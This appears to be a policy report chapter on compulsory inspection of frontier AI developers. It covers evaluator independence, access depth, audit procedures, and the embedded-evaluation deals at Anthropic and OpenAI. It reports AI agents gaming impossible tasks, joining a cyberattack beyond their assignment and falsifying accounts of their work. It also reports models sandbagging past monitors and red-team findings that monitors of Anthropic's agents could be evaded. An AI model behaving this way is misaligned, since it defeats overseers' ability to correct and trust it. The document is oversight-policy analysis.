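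Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, an average of at least $200 million a year.

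Anthropic and Accenture already did business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A damaging report from Accenture's evaluators could therefore hurt a product that many of their colleagues help clients use. NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation deal addressed this potential conflict of interest.

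Choosing another developer's model would not remove the conflict. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture expects to evaluate other developers too.

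Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help the firm evaluate models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that it is awkward to announce an arrangement while saying it should work differently.

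Urgency is a fair reason to start inspections before a public fund exists, but a weaker reason to choose a business partner as the inspector. Developers could set up a pooled fund by contract without waiting for Congress.

On the day of the announcement, a public letter set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. More than 100 AI researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most prominent scientists. An evaluator should not:

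- be owned or governed by a frontier AI company;
- have other significant commercial business with one;
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to meet the condition on ownership but not the one on other business. Whether it meets the condition on payment depends on the contract. Even a fixed fee can make an evaluator cautious if the developer decides whether to renew the contract.

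METR comes closer to meeting the conditions, and Anthropic was discussing a role in which METR would use its own funds. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

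METR's contracts can also limit it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. A compulsory regime could let the developer correct errors and ask for secrets to be removed, but leave the final wording to the evaluator or a regulator.

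### Capture, pay and changing sides

Inspectors are *captured* when they start to serve the companies they inspect, which can happen without bribery. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer faces similar pressure.

ARI would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer, and would rotate both private and government teams. The cap can't be very tight in such a small industry. If only five developers pay for verification, even a verifier that works equally for all of them gets 20% of its income from each. The drawback of rotation is that a new team has to learn a developer's systems before it can notice anything odd. Re-checking some of the tests is probably better protection, and repeating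 a fifth of them would add very roughly a fifth to the cost of testing.

The *pay gap* is mostly a problem for governments. As an invented example, suppose an inspectorate needs 60 technical staff and has to pay each of them $750,000 a year instead of $250,000. The extra cost is $30 million a year, or $6 million for each of five developers, which is about 0.2% of what a company at FRONTIER's top-tier threshold spends on AI. A levy could easily cover this. Politicians would find it harder to defend paying inspectors far more than the officials in charge of them, and other agencies might lose their best technical staff to the inspectorate. The law should fix the levy in advance so that developers can't threaten to cut it after a bad report.

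*Movement of staff* between developers and inspectors is harder to restrict without losing expertise. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A ban on hiring from developers would therefore exclude many of the best candidates.

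A cooling-off period for inspectors who leave is more practical. If 10 of the 60 inspectors left each year and the government paid their salaries for 12 months while they stayed away from developers, it would cost $7.5 million a year. The rule would still deter some recruits, since a year is a long time to be away from frontier AI.

Staff hired from a developer may own shares in it that they can't yet sell. Barring them from inspecting their former employer isn't enough, because a harsh report on a rival could make their shares more valuable. Until they can sell, they could design tests and train other inspectors, but they should not judge any developer. The inspectorate would then be paying for expertise it could only partly use.

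## What inspectors examine and how an inspection runs

Even well-paid, independent inspectors can miss a danger if the company is required to show them very little. An inspector who can read a model's replies but not its training records will struggle to explain the model's behavior.

### What each kind of access can show

*Queries*, in which an inspector sends a model prompts and reads the replies, are good for proving that a model can do something, such as write a working attack on a piece of software. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better prompt might have succeeded or the model might have been deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when told to, could do badly on tests on purpose in ways that escaped even monitors built to catch this. They also mention Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model prone to chasing rewards. Anthropic's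 automated tests did not detect severe misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals its developer did not intend) in the model, yet it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

An inspector who has the *weights* can run the model without the company's filters, train it further to see whether a hidden ability appears, and examine its internal calculations. *Checkpoints* show how the model changed during training. During one phase of training, the rate at which the outputs of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of scheming can also increase during training and then disappear from view, so an inspector who sees only the final version may miss them.

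*Training data and logs* help explain where a behaviour came from and what agents did. Anthropic has reported that a configuration error made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such rewards could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. An inspector would be much more likely to find this kind of error in the training records than by questioning the finished model. Logs are more useful if they include the agents' reasoning. In METR's research, monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read that reasoning, and 52% when they could not.

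*Staff and documents* show what people knew and decided. No test of a model would have revealed that OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue. An engineer may admit in person that nobody follows a documented procedure. But staff can be wrong about their own systems, so an inspector needs to compare what they say with the logs.

An audit can draw the wrong conclusion about a company even when its findings about what it examined are all correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The auditors may have looked at the best-behaved model, or at settings that the company later changed. Components that are safe on their own may be dangerous in combination, and a company may protect its product well but not its model weights. Even a thorough inspection of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have missed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging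 Face.

### How much difference access makes

Developers resist deep access because it exposes trade secrets, so legislators need to know what it adds to an inspection. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), using automated auditors called probes. Each probe was a small neural network that they trained on examples with known answers and then tested on new ones. They varied the probe's depth of access to a model, number of queries and size, and repeated each combination 64 times.

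At first the probe had access only to the model's answer. Access then expanded to include the numerical scores behind the answer, and later the *hidden layers*, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.

The probes had three tasks:

1. Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models for this.
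2. Detect when a developer passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. This used 1,500 small models.
3. Decide whether a language model's reply is a lie. This used four published models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

The score for the first task is the average error in the estimate. For the other two, it is the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

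| Task | Deeper access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04–0.10 if the probe is fairly large | Cuts it by 0.02–0.10 |
| Swapped responses | Adds about 0.19 to the score in all | Help up to about 100 per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each later one adds 0.01 or less | Add 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

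Asking more questions works well for detecting unequal treatment, because unequal treatment is a property of a model's answers. For detecting swapped responses, a probe that saw only the answer scored 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it used. The models tested were tiny and gave yes-or-no answers, and a language model's long replies would give an auditor more evidence. Still, an inspector connected to a company's API has to trust that the replies come from the right model. Letting inspectors run the model themselves removes much of this problem.

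On lies, a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98.

That figure overstates how well the probes work, because they had trained on the same kind of lie, in which someone had instructed the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones, and extra data often slightly lowered the score on unfamiliar lies. Inspectors will mostly be looking for deception they have not seen before, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how useful such a tool would be to them.

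Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit, because an auditor can sometimes substitute one for another. This is good advice for a fairness audit, where a company could reasonably offer more queries to protect its secrets. The advice is riskier when the company might be hiding something. The study covers only three tasks, and some of its scores are the best of 64 attempts, which a real auditor could not count on matching. It also did not vary access to training data, documents or staff.

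### What the four assurance levels promise

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels also cover these other sources. The table summarises each level and includes their cost estimates, which they call loose and highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice |
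| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
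| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering; hardware checks; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

A law can provide some of what level three requires by entitling inspectors to examine any system and question any employee. But to rule out a hidden training run, inspectors also need a reliable account of how the company used all its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically challenging. Level four depends even more on tools that do not yet exist.

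Level two is the most a statute could sensibly demand now. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers and thought it could be ready by mid-2026 if people invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. The statute could also grant the wider powers of level three, so that inspectors already have the legal authority they need when the tools improve.

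### Before the visit

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions to settle for an embedded assessment: what evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms apply, what becomes public, and who is told about serious problems. They wrote mainly for evaluators and developers negotiating a contract. In a compulsory inspection, the statute and the inspectors would settle most of these questions.

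The *scope* can be a short list of systems or the whole company. A short list is quicker to inspect, exposes fewer secrets and is easier to defend in court, but a wide scope lets inspectors follow a problem from one team to another. Charnock and colleagues would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and the models' alignment. They would also have developers grant further requests unless they give a specific reason to refuse. A statute could grant wide powers, require a written order for each visit that names its legal basis and first targets, and provide a quick way to extend that order. The order is too narrow if the company's most frequent answer to requests is that they are out of scope.

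*Notice* gives a company time to vet inspectors, prepare laptops and free up staff, but also time to hide or fix problems. Unannounced visits are standard in food safety and drug manufacturing because inspectors want to see ordinary conditions. Charnock and colleagues point out that surprise adds little when the evidence is hard to alter in advance, so inspectors could announce a long series of model tests but arrive without warning to look at logs and permissions. If a company deletes many records or introduces several new policies between the notice and the visit, that suggests the inspectors should have come unannounced.

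How much a surprise visit achieves depends partly on how long inspectors stay. A fixed visit is easy to plan but may end before the inspectors understand the system. If fixed visits always end with the same questions open, they are too short. A flexible visit ends when the inspectors have answered their questions, though they and the developer may disagree about when that is. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, as at American nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors. Resident inspectors notice changes sooner but may grow too close to the staff. Having colleagues based elsewhere review their findings reduces that risk.

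*Preservation* has to start before the inspectors arrive, because a duty to keep only what they request comes too late for records that a system discards automatically. At OpenAI, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because their working environments had been reset or their runs had ended early. But a duty to keep everything would be expensive and would create a large store of sensitive data. The best compromise is probably a standing duty to log tests and internal agents for a fixed period, and a freeze on relevant checkpoints and software when an inspection begins. Gaps in the records are most worrying when they fall in the runs being inspected.

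### During the visit

The *workspace* can be at the company or at the inspectorate. Working at the company keeps weights and training data on the company's machines. In European Central Bank inspections, the inspected bank provides a lockable office with individual workstations and read-only access to its systems. But a company that controls the machines may be able to watch the tests and prepare for the same questions next time. If engineers start fixing a fault that inspectors have looked at but not yet mentioned, the workspace is not private. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that protect both sides. They report that Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried one that uses secure hardware, though only with small systems not in production.

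Inspectors can choose runs and logs at random or because they look suspicious. Random sampling shows how common a problem is and does not depend on anyone's theory of where to look, while a targeted search is better for finding rare events. According to Wijk and colleagues, the July test at OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the message board. If the total was 30,000, one agent in 25 used the board, and a random sample of 75 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one that did. If only one agent in 1,000 had used it, inspectors would have needed about 3,000 transcripts for the same chance, and each transcript was extremely long.

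Inspectors must draw the sample themselves from a complete list of runs. If the runs listed don't add up to the computing power the company used, the list is probably incomplete. Even a small gap in monitoring can contain the most dangerous activity. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the attack.

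In *interviews*, the main choice is whether a manager or company lawyer may attend. A lawyer can protect the employee's rights and prevent accidental disclosure of unrelated secrets, but employees speak more freely alone. A statute could exclude managers and let employees bring their own adviser. Written questionnaires are also useful because inspectors can compare answers across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that used one with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move their discussions elsewhere. Identical phrases from several employees, or an internal channel that goes quiet when inspectors join it, would suggest this is happening.

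*Independent tests* can repeat the company's work to check whether it reported only its good results, or try something new to look for problems the company never looked for. Inspectors must also choose whether to test the live system or a copy. A live test shows whether a warning from the monitor reaches a person who acts on it, but it might set off false alarms or disrupt real work. A copy is safer but may differ from the system in use, so it could pass a test that the live system fails. The statute should protect inspectors from lawsuits over testing they do in good faith and within their scope.

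### From draft findings to follow-up

Inspectors can share draft findings with the company as they go or wait until the end. Sharing early helps them correct mistakes. The investigators at OpenAI first thought that a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. But a company may persuade inspectors to soften each finding before anyone else has read it. The inspectorate should keep every draft and ask for an explanation if a conclusion becomes milder without new evidence.

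The *company's reply* can be a list of factual corrections or a veto. A company needs the right to correct errors because a wrong finding could seriously damage its business. It does not need to approve the conclusions, and inspectors can publish its disagreement beside their own view. The reply also needs a firm deadline so that the company cannot delay publication by replying late.

*Redaction* is harder because the company knows best which details are secret, but also has the strongest reason to hide embarrassing findings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed letting developers remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. A company could call almost any bad news commercially sensitive, so a regulator should read the full text and settle disputes. Inspectors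 should say whether each removal affects their conclusions. A report is too heavily redacted if readers can no longer see how the evidence supports the findings.

Courts could also order disclosure of confidential reports. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies that fear such orders could put less in writing, so the statute should state when others can obtain an inspector's files.

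*Publication* ranges from nothing to a detailed account of the evidence. A bare statement that an inspection took place protects secrets best, but the public may take it for a clean result, and a company that advertises the inspection may get credit it doesn't deserve. A summary gives people the result but doesn't let them judge it. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Details of a weakness could help an attacker, so inspectors might withhold them until the company has fixed it.

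Under a contract, *escalation* means deciding whether to take a serious problem to a senior employee, the board or the government. A senior employee can act fastest but may want to play the problem down. The board has more authority but knows less about the problem. In a compulsory inspection the government already knows, so the remaining question is when officials must warn people outside the company. Hugging Face would have wanted to know immediately whose agents were in its servers. During an ongoing attack, inspectors should warn those affected before discussing the wording of a draft report.

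*Follow-up* can rely on the company's word that it has fixed a fault or on another test. Accepting the company's word takes inspectors no extra work and may be enough for a minor fault. For a serious fault, inspectors should test variations on the original problem, because an engineer may have fixed only the example in the report. If the same finding appears in two consecutive reports, that means nobody is enforcing the first one.

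### Three weeks at Anthropic

One person, David Rein, carried out METR's assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. He attacked some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. Anthropic had described many of these systems in a report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. METR (2026) says Anthropic gave him substantial access to systems and information and made staff available throughout.

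Rein found that some agent activity was not monitored at all and that the monitors could be made to miss harmful behaviour. METR called one of the flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that testing through an API would have missed it. Anthropic fixed another flaw within 24 hours. The exercise also produced examples of covert attacks by agents that can be used as test material.

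METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report. Outsiders can only partly check that judgement, because the published account omits some of the supporting context without marking each omission. The account also doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises a flag, including whether a person reviews it in time. That is a large gap, since OpenAI's staff later received an alert and misjudged it. The account doesn't describe a formal procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic had declined to act, and METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a return visit.

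In October, METR's *Updates* reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested the company's monitoring for three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities. Two exercises can't show how common such flaws are, but they suggest that a few skilled people can find some quickly.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, nine days after the company discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach. They had planned to stay two days. After they questioned how OpenAI had put together the data for their first report, the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. A second report noted that the data was incomplete, and they returned on 15 and 16 August to work with a fuller set.

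The investigators worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI gave them free use of its models to analyse this material. That use was worth roughly $400,000, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire level-one audit would cost.

The investigators worked out how the agents had organised themselves. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and began looking for a way to cheat that would work for all of them. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications of what an agent had done.

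Wijk and colleagues were limited to seven agreed questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. Their analysis covered only agents that had used the message board, so it provides little information about the others. They had no direct access to the main model or the infrastructure data, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

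The final text also depended on OpenAI. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations to protect its intellectual property. The investigators state at the start of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This helps, but readers cannot verify it.

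### What compulsion would have added

At Anthropic, an inspector with legal powers could have chosen which systems to test and traced a warning from the monitor to the person responsible for acting on it. The inspector could also have returned to check every fix, whereas METR reported in March only that Anthropic had patched some of the vulnerabilities. Even with these powers, the inspector might not have found many more flaws in those three weeks, because Anthropic was already cooperating and its staff explained how things worked. If employees treat a government inspector as an opponent, the inspector may need longer to learn the same things.

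Mandatory inspection would have made much more difference at OpenAI. Inspectors could have started with the message boards in May, queried the research model, examined the server data and compared the company's public account with its records. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Inspectors could have published basic facts after a few days and continued investigating, without needing an invitation for each visit.

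Inspectors with legal powers could not have recovered the missing transcripts unless a duty to keep them had already applied. They would also have faced the same mass of data, and would have needed more people or more time to read more of it themselves and rely less on AI agents.

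## How AI developers have responded

A developer can weaken a legally required inspection by answering late, defining its subject narrowly or making staff nervous about talking. It may have a defensible reason each time, because developers hold secrets that rivals and hackers want. But some developers have asked for stricter laws while bargaining hard over what evaluators may see, so it is often difficult to tell a real concern from an excuse.

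### Disputing the harm

Frontier developers have disputed particular claims about their models but have rarely denied that the models can be dangerous. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. This would be important if true, because monitors catch more bad behaviour when they can read an agent's reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He also said he was worried about starting an industry race to build models that nobody can monitor.

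Pachocki may well be right about the report. Journalists working from leaks get technical details wrong, and a company can't fully correct the errors without describing its design. His denial would be more convincing if someone independent could check the evidence for it. A law could require a developer that disputes a reported danger to give inspectors the relevant records within, say, ten working days, and penalise it for misleading the inspectors.

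The AI industry resembles the leaded petrol industry in its control of the evidence. Robert Kehoe told critics of leaded petrol to prove harm while his industry-funded laboratory did most of the research. AI evaluators also depend on the industry, though more for access than for money. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC (2026). It still cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

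The parallel with Kehoe does not extend to what AI companies tell the public. He spent decades reassuring people, whereas leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta put their names to a 2025 paper on preserving the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block models that fail external tests. But it is easier for a company to publicise a general risk than to open its records of a particular failure, and a warning can make the company look responsible. Legislators should give developers some credit for candour but not accept it as a substitute for access to those records.

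### Voluntary checks in place of law

On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned and warned of human extinction, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators would get desks, access badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish key findings about risks, incidents and practices without editorial control, and disclose any access Anthropic had refused them. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the plan within hours, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access".

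Ough suggests that Amodei's plan might last because it could keep legislators from interfering with the companies. He also notes that OpenAI created a safety unit, Superalignment, in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord sets no terms for these reviews. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

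Three other companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had already signed agreements in May for some government testing by CAISI, the federal testing centre. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is a different role from independent evaluator. Developers can also learn the questions used in voluntary tests, a technical weakness that Google DeepMind has worked on. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers wrote in a post about confidential tests that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

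There are good reasons to begin with voluntary checks. Anthropic has pointed out that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A statute that fixed a poor method would be slow to change. But it is hard to hold a company to a promise that outsiders can't check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman reaffirmed in 2024 a pledge to devote at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety, after Jan Leike, who had worked on safety there, said the company had not kept it. Because the dispute was about a simple quantity, an inspector with the company's computing records could have settled it.

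A company that sees voluntary checks as a trial run should be willing to have the same terms made law later. If it cites its voluntary pledge as a reason to drop a bill, it is probably trying to avoid a legal duty. Legislators can test a company's intent by writing the terms of its pledge into a statute that takes effect on a fixed date, and by counting the evaluators' earlier work towards the first inspection.

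### Slow access

European officials had to talk to Anthropic for months before they got access to Mythos, and in May they still had no power to demand it.

Anthropic had good reason to be careful. It had withheld Mythos from the public because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, so a stolen login might have caused serious damage. But it had given Britain's AISI early access, which shows that it could share the model safely with at least one government body. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was stalling, because AISI had already tested many unreleased models and the Commission may have wanted different terms.

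The September pledges also took time to carry out. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's. OpenAI's 65 days was quick for a set of contracts about trade secrets, but longer than the seven weeks between the first signs of trouble at the company and the attack on Hugging Face.

A company with a genuine security concern can usually name it and say what would resolve it, such as vetting the testers or giving them a secure room. Officials should be more suspicious if the company raises a new objection after each concession, or if ordinary customers get the model during the talks. The legal remedy is a short default deadline that only a judge can extend, with a daily penalty for missing it. The company should also have to hand over undisputed material immediately, so that a dispute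 over the model's weights doesn't delay access to its logs.

### The November programme at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's programme, four organisations examine different parts of its safety work. Apollo Research and METR have evaluated OpenAI's models before. Transluce, a research lab, will check OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal calculations. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which TheZvi quotes at length.

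| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; pre-approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks | One run; a broader assessment of monitoring still under negotiation |
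| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI wrote that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among these resources. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and design its own experiments. Apollo will test specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that no model has attempted this during internal use.

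OpenAI's four assessors have less access than its employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. TheZvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessment teams.

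OpenAI explains the arrangement by saying that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The programme plausibly satisfies the accord, since almost any outside evaluation would.

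Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what both chief executives promised. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

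The exclusion of architecture shows why the scope of inspection is hard to settle. A new architecture may be a developer's most valuable secret, and an evaluator who later joined a rival would still know it. But some researchers fear that new architectures will let models reason without writing out the steps, and an evaluator who can't see the design may struggle to judge how serious this is. The statute could let one or two cleared inspectors study the design on the company's premises but not take notes away.

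An exclusion is easier to justify when it protects a particular secret, such as customers' names, than when it puts a whole subject off limits, such as every training run except one. Legislators can therefore open the whole company to inspection by default and require the developer to apply for each exclusion and give reasons. They should also let inspectors choose their own staff, subject to security checks and objections about specific conflicts of interest.

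### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of the Astra leak. In September its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators.

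In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed, and denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the statement in full. OpenAI later told the Journal that staff were not allowed to use Signal for this, but that it also had other reasons for dismissing them.

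All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says the company told him, without details or anything in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with him. The proposal asked developers not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.
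- Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its designs, and it may be unable to explain the case publicly without revealing more. But the dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to third parties even if OpenAI was fully justified, because nobody has told them which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid of such conversations, and Balesni wrote much the same on X.

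OpenAI's rules on what employees can say have caused disputes before. In April 2024 it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed. In May it removed contract clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke their stock options.

The terms of the November programme tightly control contact between OpenAI employees and Apollo. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could prevent an engineer from accidentally revealing a secret, but it would also prevent an engineer from reporting a manager in confidence. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Anthropic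 takes a simpler approach with METR, telling employees to share information unless it falls into listed categories.

A law could give every employee the right to speak privately to an inspector about anything within the inspection's scope, including trade secrets, since the inspector would also have to keep them confidential. The right would not cover telling a journalist or a rival. If a company dismissed someone who had recently spoken to inspectors, it would have to give written reasons to the employee and the inspectorate, and a tribunal could order reinstatement. A company with a sound case would lose little by having to prove it in private, but a dismissal would be much harder to defend if the company had applied its rules only to staff who had helped an investigation.

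### Control of the published report

Days after Amodei promised evaluators freedom from editorial control, OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

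Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

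The companies' main fear was that evaluators working inside one developer would take its secrets to another. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluation teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Observation would protect secrets, but it would also show the company what the team had found suspicious. Barring work at two developers at once is reasonable for an individual, but applying the rule to a whole organisation would prevent a body as small as METR from comparing companies.

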